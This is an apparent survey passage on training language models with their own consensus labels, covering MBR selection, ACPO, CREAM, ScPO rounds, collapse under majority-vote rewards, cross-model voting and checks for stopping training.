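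### Average utility against the other samples

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection is a more general form of the same idea. It treats each of the k samples in turn as if it were a reference answer, and scores a response y by its average utility:

S(y) = (1/k) Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

The utility u can be any measure of how good a response is, given a reference. S(y) is the vote share if u is 1 for a matching final answer and 0 otherwise, and the average in the matrix above if u is cosine similarity. Unlike cosine similarity, some utilities change when the response and reference are swapped. For example, a full explanation may score well against a brief one, while the brief one scores badly against the full one.

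Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) were early to build DPO pairs this way, in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Their utility was BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. They ranked 8 to 32 translations of each sentence and usually formed two pairs, preferring the best to the middle one and the middle one to the worst. On Chinese-to-English translation, training on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ-mt from 77.0 to 78.7 on COMET, a separate quality metric. Using MBR to select among 32 translations from the model before DPO gave 78.3, so training provided the benefit of MBR selection without the need to generate and compare 32 translations for each new sentence.

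For general instructions, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, used a language model as the utility. They drew 12 responses per prompt, and Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade text, scored each response from 1 to 5 against each of the others as a reference, which requires 132 comparisons. They then paired the response with the highest average score with the one with the lowest. The closest baseline used the same judge to grade each response without a reference. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 and MT-Bench scores out of ten for Llama 2 after three rounds of unweighted DPO.

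| Pairs | Win rate, 7B | Win rate, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Judge without references | 6.4% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| Judge with peer samples as references | 8.9% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |

Part of the gain may come from averaging, since one bad grade has less effect when it is one of eleven. The two methods had almost the same win rates after one round, and the difference grew later.

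Prometheus is a second model, so these labels are not entirely self-generated. In a variant closer to self-training, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B judged responses from a model trained from the base version. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.52, compared with 7.55 when Prometheus was the judge.

### Facts that recur

Comparing whole responses can hide a single false statement in an otherwise typical text. Atomic consistency preference optimisation (ACPO) compares smaller units. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, describe these steps:

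1. Draw 30 responses to a factual question.
2. Split each response into sentences and treat each sentence as one fact.
3. Embed all the sentences and cluster those with similar meanings.
4. Give a sentence +1 if its cluster has at least two members, and −1 if it stands alone.
5. Add up the points for each response, and pair the highest total with the lowest.
6. Train with unweighted DPO.

ACPO's threshold of two responses is low. Suppose a false claim appears in a twentieth of a model's responses. When it appears in one response, there is a 77% chance that at least one of the other 29 repeats it, and the claim then earns the same point as a fact found in all 30. ACPO therefore penalises one-off inventions but not occasional mistakes. Raising the threshold to three did not help. For the small model Phi-3 Mini, factual precision on biographies fell from 51.8% to 50.4%, and the number of claims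 fell from 67 to 49.

The closest baseline, FactAlign, trains on facts that a retrieval system has checked against Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports, with the average number of claims in brackets.

| Model and test | Before training | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general topics | 79.8% (121) | 83.3% (120) | 82.1% (144) |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 55.9% (61) | 57.1% (57) | 58.0% (68) |
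| Phi-3 Mini, general topics | 78.0% (90) | 81.2% (114) | 84.6% (71) |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7% (88) | 47.1% (101) | 51.8% (67) |

ACPO used no outside source of facts, yet it beat FactAlign in three of the four cases and scored 1.95 points higher on average across all four. But a model can raise its precision by leaving claims out. Multiplying precision by the number of claims suggests that ACPO training reduced the unsupported claims in Phi-3 Mini's biographies from about 52 to 32, while supported claims went from about 37 to 35. By the same estimate, FactAlign's biographies had about 48 supported claims and 53 unsupported ones.

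The scoring rule explains why the two models moved in opposite directions. If a response has n sentences and a share f of them recur, its score is n(2f − 1). A longer response therefore scores higher when more than half of its sentences recur, and lower when fewer than half do. Phi-3 Mini had more one-off facts than Llama, and its chosen responses were about 6% shorter than its rejected ones, while Llama's were about 5% longer.

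Length alone does not account for the gain in precision. When Chen and colleagues trained Phi-3 Mini to prefer the longest response, its precision on biographies was 41.3%. Training it to prefer the shortest gave 42.8%, with only 11 claims. Dividing the score by n would remove the direct link with length, although short responses might then win too easily.

### Length, repetition and the typical response

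The choice of similarity measure affects which responses score highly for agreement. Wu and colleagues tested several measures without any training, using each to select one of 30 responses from each of five Llama models. The table shows the average change in length-corrected win rate compared with always generating the most probable next token.

| Selected response | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Longest | −3.5 |
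| Highest average cosine similarity | −1.4 |
| Highest average word overlap | +1.3 |
| Highest grade without a reference | +1.7 |
| Highest average grade against the other samples | +3.6 |

The embedding model in this test tended to select longer responses, perhaps because a long response overlaps with more of the others. Wu and colleagues suspect that embeddings also miss small differences between similar texts. For example, "Take the tablets with food" and "Never take the tablets with food" share most of their words but give opposite instructions. A different embedding model gained 1.6 points on two of the Llama models, so not all embedding models are equally weak. Selecting responses by word overlap gave small gains, but using it to choose pairs for DPO gave little improvement, and the results declined in the third round.

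Training can also exploit a flaw in the measure. Yang and colleagues varied β, which controls how close the model stays to its reference model. They used BLEURT, not COMET, as the utility for constructing the preference pairs.

| β | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

With β = 0.1, the score on BLEURT, the training measure, rose by more than four points, while COMET fell by almost six. The translations had become repetitive, which apparently did not lower their BLEURT scores. Anyone who trains on similarity should therefore evaluate with a different measure, and preferably with human raters as well.

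Preferring typical responses also narrows the range of what a model writes. After semantic voting, the embeddings of responses from Qwen2.5 7B were 11% to 21% less spread out, although the variety of words hardly changed. This may be harmless in translation, where good versions resemble each other, but in advice or creative writing, a consensus score does not separate unusual good responses from unusual bad ones.

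### Agreement between successive versions

*CREAM* (consistency regularised self-rewarding; Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares rankings of responses instead of the responses themselves. It assumes that a preference is less reliable if two versions of the model rank the responses differently.

1. Draw five responses to each prompt.
2. Rank them by implicit reward, which is how much training has raised each response's log-probability since the initial model.
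3. Rank the same responses with the previous version of the model.
4. Compute Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs that both versions put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.
5. Convert it to C = (1 + τ)/2 and average C over all prompts.
6. Pair the current version's top response with its bottom one, and train with the loss Cℓ(z) + (1 − C)ℓ(−z).

Five responses make ten pairs. If the two versions agree on eight of them, τ is 0.6 and C is 0.8. The loss is then lowest at βg = ln 4, or 1.39.

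This is the soft-label loss with p = C. Because of the averaging in step 5, every pair in a round gets the same label, whether or not the two versions agree on that pair. In practice, CREAM is conservative DPO with a flip rate determined by the model's own instability.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of questions in science, common sense and mathematics. The fixed soft label is the best value that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

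| Labels | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Hard, with a constant weight of 0.25 | 81.3% | 81.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fixed soft label | 80.9% | 81.3% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |

Before these rounds, Llama 3 scored 80.2% and Llama 2 scored 49.4%. The soft label clearly prevented harm to Llama 2, but a fixed value did nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from softening in general. On Llama 3, the measured C added two points in the second round. All these questions have checkable answers, so the scores give little information about essays or advice.

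Wang and colleagues also report a puzzling average C of 0.39 in the first round. A label below one half favours the rejected response, and with this label the loss is lowest at βg = −0.45. The first round must then have trained Llama 3 mildly against its own rankings, yet its accuracy rose by 1.5 points. The initial model has no change from itself to measure, so its ranking uses plain log-probability instead, and the low agreement may be an artefact of this difference.

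In the next round C was 0.92, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the two versions share most of what they have learned, and the newer one trained on labels derived from the older one's rankings. Replacing the previous version with a separate reward model raised Llama 2's first-round average from 48.8% to 50.2% but made no real difference to Llama 3.

### Agreement after discussion

In multi-agent consensus alignment (MACA), the debate method of Samanta and colleagues, three copies of the model vote only after reading each other's reasoning. MACA's pairs raised accuracy on MATH more than pairs from an ordinary vote did, but the method still needs final answers that a program can match.

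Discussion among copies of the model helps if one copy finds the mistake in another's reasoning, but it destroys information if the copies merely conform. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and each copy is right 60% of the time, independently of the others.

| Vote | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0, before discussion | 28% | 77% |
| 2 to 1, before discussion | 72% | 60% |
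| 3 to 0, after all copies adopt the majority answer | 100% | 65% |

With conformity, the majority is still right 65% of the time overall, but the vote no longer shows which labels are safer and which are riskier. Partial conformity has a milder effect of the same kind. If the votes of three copies have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of 1.5 independent votes.

MACA does not weight prompts by their vote margins. A weighted version, which Samanta and colleagues did not test, could take the label from the answers given after the debate and the weight from the answers given before it, when the copies were still independent.

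### Choosing pairs or weighting them

No method in this group has tested a separate agreement weight for each pair.

| Method | What it compares | Pair | Use of the agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic voting | Embeddings of whole responses | Most over least typical in the largest cluster | Chooses the pair |
| MBR selection | Each response with every other | Highest over lowest average utility | Chooses the pair |
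| ACPO | Sentences | Most over fewest net recurring facts | Chooses the pair |
| CREAM | Rankings by two versions of a model | Top over bottom of the current ranking | Sets one soft label per round |
| MACA | Final answers after debate | Each majority over each minority response | Chooses the pairs |

The closest test is a variant of semantic voting that uses the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Performance fluctuated noticeably when Jiang and colleagues used the exact scores, and much less when they rounded the scores to five levels. Small differences in similarity are apparently mostly noise. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues got a BLEURT score of 60.4 when they trained on every pair of neighbours in a ranking of 32 translations, and 63.9 when they trained on only the best and worst.

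Kendall's τ roughly indicates how much weight a preference pair should get. Jiang and colleagues compared semantic-voting rankings of translations with those of a learned quality metric and found τ between 0.10 and 0.24. If the quality metric is right, τ is also the average weight a random pair should get, because it is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A pair made up of the most and least typical responses should probably get more weight, but still much less than 1.

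A practical weighting scheme would therefore group pairs into a few broad bands by score difference. People could compare the two responses in a sample of pairs from each band, without seeing the labels. A band's weight would be the share of pairs on which they agree with the label minus the share on which they disagree. If agreement is no higher in the top band than in the bottom one, the score is useful only for choosing pairs. If the longer response usually wins in the top band, the sample should be split by length before anyone relies on the weights.

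## Repeated rounds, rising agreement and collapse

After each round of training, ScPO samples new responses from the updated model, votes on them, and uses that model as the reference for the next round of DPO. Training favours majority answers, so their vote shares rise whether or not the labels are right. The pair weights rise too, and gradually stop separating good pairs from bad ones.

### How the weights lose their meaning

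The table shows this for a problem with two possible answers and eight samples. A unanimous vote has a margin of 1 in the table, which is the weight ScPO gives when the rejected response comes from extra high-temperature samples.

| Long-run share of the more common answer | Average vote margin | All eight samples agree | Less common answer wins the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.32 | 2% | 17% |
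| 80% | 0.61 | 17% | 1% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 66% | under 0.01% |

Suppose the model's most common answer starts with 80% of the samples on problems where it is right and 60% where it is wrong. Pairs from the first group then have an average weight of 0.61, nearly twice the second group's 0.32. If training raises the shares to 98% and 95%, the average weights become 0.96 and 0.90, and the first group's advantage almost disappears.

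By then, the errors that weighting handles best, those caused by unlucky samples, are also gone. The remaining wrong labels occur where the population majority is wrong, and they get close to full weight.

Without the extra samples, unanimous prompts drop out of training. At a share of 95%, 83% of the votes that still yield a pair are split 7 to 1, so most pairs get the same weight, 0.75, and weighting has little effect.

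### Three rounds of ScPO

Prasad and colleagues found that the average vote share of the chosen answer rose with every round on GSM8K, MATH and ZebraLogic. They suggest three causes: the model becomes more accurate, preference training makes its responses less varied, and the model learns to give in a single sample the answer that a vote would have selected.

The next table shows how accuracy changed for Llama-3 8B.

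| Round | GSM8K, single answer | GSM8K, eight-way vote | MATH, single answer | MATH, eight-way vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.03% | 71.49% | 17.36% | 25.70% |
| 2 | 63.91% | 71.11% | 19.72% | 24.58% |
| 3 | 64.21% | 70.81% | 19.76% | 24.66% |

The accuracy of the vote matters most for further training, because the vote supplies the next round's labels. That accuracy stopped improving after the first round. In the second round it fell by 0.4 and 1.1 points, which could be due to chance but gives no sign of better labels. Single answers became more accurate while the vote did not, and the gain from voting on GSM8K shrank from 10.5 points to 6.6.

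The vote's accuracy also stayed flat when Prasad and colleagues trained on correct answers instead, at 72.93% and then 72.56% on GSM8K and 26.88% in both rounds on MATH, so the stall does not prove that wrong majorities were spreading. Some of it probably comes from the loss of variety that preference training causes even with good labels. Poor labels may make it worse, since the vote's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.98% to 61.25% with a reward model's labels.

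The vote can also keep improving after the first round. With Llama-3.1 8B, the second round of ScPO raised the vote's accuracy from 71.95% to 75.13% on GSM8K and from 27.74% to 30.10% on MATH.

### The pull of the first majority

Theoretical work from 2026 explains where this process leads if it continues. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse reinforcement learning in which a response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The best model under this reward has the same form as the one behind DPO. If the majority answer has a share p before an update, a complete update changes it to

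p′ = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. With β = 1, a share of 40% grows to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout, which is plausible with many samples, and every update raises its share. The final model is then the original model restricted to responses that give that answer. Real training takes only one gradient step per update, so it approaches this limit more slowly than the formula suggests.

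He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority rewards worked as well as rewards based on the answer key. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

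They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward instead of a vote. On 22 of them, training only made the model surer of its original answer. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Yet training on a problem whose rewards were mostly wrong could correct the model's answers to other problems, so overall accuracy depends on more than how the model converges on each prompt.

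### The balance at one half

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, work out which answer wins when a problem has one right answer and all wrong answers count as one. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, K the number of samples (an odd number), C the number that are right, and η the learning rate. Their analysis uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against the others in its group. On average, p changes at the rate

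dp/dt = ηp(1 − p) × E[ sign(C − K/2) × √(C(K − C)) / K ]

where E is the average over possible sets of samples. A set with a right majority pushes p up, and one with a wrong majority pushes it down. A unanimous set has no effect, because every response earns the same reward.

The average update to p has the same sign as p − 1/2, so 1/2 is an unstable equilibrium. If p starts slightly above 1/2, it rises to 1, and if it starts slightly below, it falls to 0. With several distinct wrong answers, the threshold can be lower, because the right answer can win the vote with less than half of the samples.

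### What carries over to DPO

Both analyses concern reinforcement learning with majority rewards, but the instability also appears in a simple model of repeated DPO. Suppose there are two possible answers, all responses with the same answer gain or lose probability together, and each round resets the reference model. Let ρ be the right answer's share of responses, and let L = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) be its log-odds.

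If the soft label equals the vote share and the vote reflects the true share, the soft-label loss is lowest when the right answer's log-odds have increased by L/β. The new log-odds are therefore

L′ = (1 + 1/β)L

With β = 0.5, the value used in ScPO, the log-odds triple each round. A right answer that starts with a probability of 55% rises to 65%, then 86%, then over 99%, while one that starts at 45% falls to 35%, then 14%, then below 1%. A probability of exactly 50% doesn't change, but any deviation from it grows.

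A soft label limits the margin only within a round, because the next round's vote sets a more extreme target from a new starting point. Hard labels, weighted or not, also increase the margin, but they set no finite target for it.

The convergence guarantee does not fully carry over to DPO, because DPO can make the chosen response less probable and move the lost probability to a third answer. The majority's share therefore need not rise in every round. ScPO's likelihood term makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

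A collapse after 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps also does not imply a collapse after 1,000 steps of ScPO. The reinforcement-learning experiments drew new votes at every step, whereas ScPO keeps its labels fixed for a whole round. Two or three rounds therefore give the model only two or three chances to learn from labels that its own errors have shaped.

### Near-total agreement on wrong answers

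Online DPO is closer to the reinforcement-learning setting because it samples and labels new responses at each step. Wang, Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5 1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Before training, 0.8% of the model's answers were right. During training, the accuracy of the voted labels stayed close to zero while the average vote share rose steadily towards one. Accuracy eventually fell to zero.

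PC-Dr.DPO, which trains more cautiously when a vote is weak, did not prevent this collapse. As agreement rose, it treated the wrong labels as increasingly reliable. Llama 3.2 3B, which started at 0.3%, also collapsed on these problems. Both vote-based baselines, TTRL and Co-Reward, failed with the same two models.

Collapse was less common elsewhere. PC-Dr.DPO collapsed in 2 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, TTRL and Co-Reward in 3 each, and RENT, which rewards certainty, in 11.

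The AIME runs that did not collapse also seem to have ended in nearly complete agreement among samples. Each score averages 32 samples on each of 30 problems, so it need not match a whole number of problems. Yet seven of PC-Dr.DPO's eight scores from these runs do, such as 13.3% for four out of 30. One would expect this if the model got each problem right either every time or never.

On easier problems, the same convergence was useful. After training on MATH500, Llama 3.2 3B solved about 90% of the problems that its initial vote had got right, and the small Qwen mathematics model solved nearly all of them. Both also solved a few that the initial vote had got wrong. The vote's accuracy before training is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the model's accuracy after training.

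### Why more training problems can make collapse likelier

A model can also collapse by giving the same answer to every problem, even when most of its labels are correct at first. He et al. found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to the parameters that the problems share.

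In Ding's simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a bias common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the common bias. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Each problem supplies only 1/N of the training signal, so uᵢ changes more slowly as N grows. The common bias v collects the signal from every problem, so its growth rate does not depend on N.

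A small common bias grows while the model is undecided. With three samples per vote, this means while it gives + between 21% and 79% of the time. Once the model has settled on an answer to each problem, the bias fades. More problems delay that point and give the bias longer to grow, until it overturns answers on problems that originally favoured the other side. The critical number of problems is approximately

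N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F(a)))

Here δ is the size of the bias that sampling noise creates at the start, and a is the size of the initial log-odds. F is the speed at which a problem settles on its own, and F* is its maximum. F equals p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the favoured answer's share.

In simulations with λ = 0.1, the model initially gave its favoured answer to each problem 62% of the time, and that answer was right on 80% of the problems. With fewer than about 536 problems, accuracy stayed near its initial level during training, but with more, it fell to chance as the model settled on the same answer for every problem.

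Ding then trained a small Transformer to compare the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. A version designed to cancel any common bias never collapsed, and adding a bias back caused collapse. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in that network.

The theory predicted individual outcomes less well. The best predictor, a simulation based on measurements of the initial network, was correct in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. One confident network had a predicted growth of zero for the common bias but still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The critical number is therefore useful as an explanation but not as a safe limit on training set size.

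Ding's experiments used majority rewards, not DPO, but a model trained with DPO also shares its parameters across problems, so a bias common to many chosen responses could build up in the same way. ScPO keeps its labels fixed within each round, which should slow this feedback. Prasad and colleagues trained for three rounds on thousands of pairs without a collapse. But the AIME run shows that a small set offers no protection when the labels are wrong from the start.

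### Self-labels against true labels

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses Knights and Knaves puzzles to measure how much a model can gain from its own labels. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. Each puzzle has one solution, which a program can check, and adding people makes the puzzle harder.

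Unlike in ScPO, the votes in this study are the model's verdicts on its own solutions. Google's Gemma 3 4B writes several solutions and judges each one several times as correct or incorrect. A solution counts as good if the share of "correct" verdicts reaches a threshold, and as bad if the share of "incorrect" verdicts does. The method discards the rest, pairs good solutions with bad ones, and trains with unweighted DPO.

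Qi and colleagues trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. For the second and third self-labelled rounds, the table gives results for the best of four thresholds.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One self-labelled round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two self-labelled rounds | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
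| Three self-labelled rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round with true labels | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One self-labelled round, then true labels | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
| Two self-labelled rounds, then true labels | 85.0% | 61.9% | 25.0% | 52.6% |

The first self-labelled round brought most of the improvement. The third may have added nothing, because three of the four thresholds gave only 40.4% to 42.6%, and average accuracy across all four was 42.2% after two rounds and 42.4% after three.

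The increase to 53.2% shows how much a true-label round can still add. But the study did not test two true-label rounds on the same puzzles, so part of the lead over 46.6% may come from having a second round.

A related experiment used harder puzzles, with four or five people, in the second round. When that round used true labels, accuracy reached 53.3% whether the first round had used self-labels or true labels. When the first round used true labels and the second used self-labels, accuracy was between 45.4% and 48.0%, close to the 46.6% before the second round.

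Qi and colleagues also found that self-labelled training made a single answer more likely to be right but barely changed the chance of finding a right answer among 32 samples. This fits the theory that such training mainly makes the model's existing answers more frequent.

The gap between results with self-labels and with true labels varied between models. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with self-labels and to 30.6% with true ones. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 51.1% with self-labels and to 53.6% with true ones. In another version, the model revised a solution after an unfavourable verdict, and the method paired the two attempts if the revision passed. This brought the 12-billion-parameter model to 52.8%, but the 1-billion-parameter model stayed at 7.8%.

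### Checks between rounds

Vote share rises both when a model improves and when it collapses, so it is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. About 200 held-out problems with known answers are enough for a basic check. After each round, the operator can sample the usual number of responses to each problem and record the average vote share and how often the majority answer is correct.

| Vote share | Accuracy of the vote | Likely explanation |
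|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The labels are improving, and another round may help |
| Rising | Flat | Single answers are catching up with the vote, and little remains to gain |
| Rising | Falling | Wrong majorities are spreading, and an earlier checkpoint is safer |

Accuracy measured on 200 problems has a standard error of about three percentage points. Using the same problems each time makes the comparison more sensitive, because the operator can count how many majority answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Some of the problems should come from the training prompts, where wrong answers become entrenched first.

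Reading the answers across problems can reveal a common bias, such as the same number appearing in unrelated solutions. But varied answers don't rule out collapse. When Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced, the small Transformer stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance because a different shared pattern replaced the first.

The labelled problems can also correct the weights. If the majority answer in 7-to-1 votes was right 90% of the time in the first round and 75% in the second, pairs from those votes should count for less in the next round, even though the vote margin is unchanged.

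### Stricter thresholds and cached answers

As agreement rises, a fixed vote threshold excludes fewer prompts. Prasad and colleagues therefore raised the threshold for the second round, to 70% of the votes on GSM8K, 60% on MATH and 50% on ZebraLogic.

They did not test the second round with the old thresholds, so the benefit of the change is unknown. In the third round on Knights and Knaves, the loosest threshold worked best and the strictest came second, which gives no reason to expect steady gains from raising the threshold. A higher threshold restores some selectivity, but a wrong answer that nearly all samples agree on passes any threshold.

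The method from Wang, Wang and colleagues protects earlier answers by caching a prompt's responses the first time all its samples agree. If a later vote favours a different answer, the method discards the new pairs and trains the model to reproduce the cached responses.

With the cache, Llama 3.2 3B finished at 58.4% on MATH500, against 56.3% without it. Label accuracy also declined during the run without the cache. These are single runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The cache preserves wrong answers as readily as right ones, and it did not prevent PC-Dr.DPO's failure on AIME 2025.

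### Votes from a different model

Training two models on each other's answers can stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. Co-RL trains two models at the same time and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, and with equal learning rates, Yang and colleagues prove that both models converge on the right answer if their initial probabilities of being right add up to more than 1, and on the wrong answer if the sum is less than 1.

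Suppose that one model is right 70% of the time on a problem and the other 40%. If each trained on its own votes, the first would end up right and the second wrong, but if they trained on their combined votes, both would end up right. If the chances were 60% and 30%, training on the combined votes would leave both wrong, although the first would have ended up right alone. The method therefore works best when each model is strong where the other is weak.

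The experiments paired Qwen models with Llama models and gave one model in each pair reworded questions. Training used only mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | Before training | Own votes (TTRL) | Other model's votes | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
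| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Differences between the models seem to matter. At the end of training, the majority answers of two models from the same family agreed on about 80% of problems. Agreement was 68% for models from different families and 60% when one model also had reworded questions. Gains over training on a model's own votes were larger where agreement was lower.

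Training on the other model's votes was also more stable. By the end of a long run, it left Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 than training on their own votes did. In the main results, however, the two methods are only 2 points apart for the Qwen model on that benchmark. Those scores probably come from before the decline, so stopping in time would have avoided most of the loss.

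For DPO, the chosen response could be one from the first model that matches the second model's majority answer, and the second model's vote margin could set the pair weight. This requires the first model to have given that answer at least once. Yang and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning, so the size of the benefit for DPO is unknown.

### Adding known answers

Semi-supervised ScPO combines pairs labelled by vote with pairs labelled from an answer key, which each have a weight of 1. The table shows results for Llama-3 8B after two rounds.

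| Source of labels | GSM8K, single answer | GSM8K, eight-way vote | MATH, single answer | MATH, eight-way vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 63.91% | 71.11% | 19.72% | 24.58% |
| Known answers | 64.29% | 72.56% | 20.32% | 26.88% |
| Both | 66.64% | 74.75% | 20.48% | 26.92% |

Adding known answers raised the accuracy of the vote by 3.6 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH compared with votes alone, which improves the labels for later rounds. But known answers supplied 5,700 of the 10,200 pairs in the second round on GSM8K, so these results do not show what a few hundred known answers would achieve.

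Rising agreement also reduces the extra weight that pairs with known answers have over voted pairs. A pair with a known answer counts twice as much as a voted pair with a margin of 0.5, but hardly more than one with a margin of 0.95. Weights based on measured accuracy would keep the two kinds of pair in proportion to their reliability.

### When to stop

Without new information from outside the model, two rounds are a reasonable limit. A third round of ScPO added 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.04 on MATH, reaching 64.21% and 19.76%. When Prasad and colleagues instead built the third round's pairs from the test questions, without their answers, accuracy was slightly higher, at 65.35% and 20.00%. Training on new questions may therefore use computation better than repeating old ones, though here the model was tested on the same new questions it had trained on.

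Online training needs more frequent checks because the labels change at every step. Without an answer key, nobody knows in advance when the decline will start, but the operator can detect it by measuring the vote's accuracy on a small labelled set. The operator can save checkpoints regularly, stop when accuracy has fallen on two successive checks, and return to the best checkpoint from before the fall.
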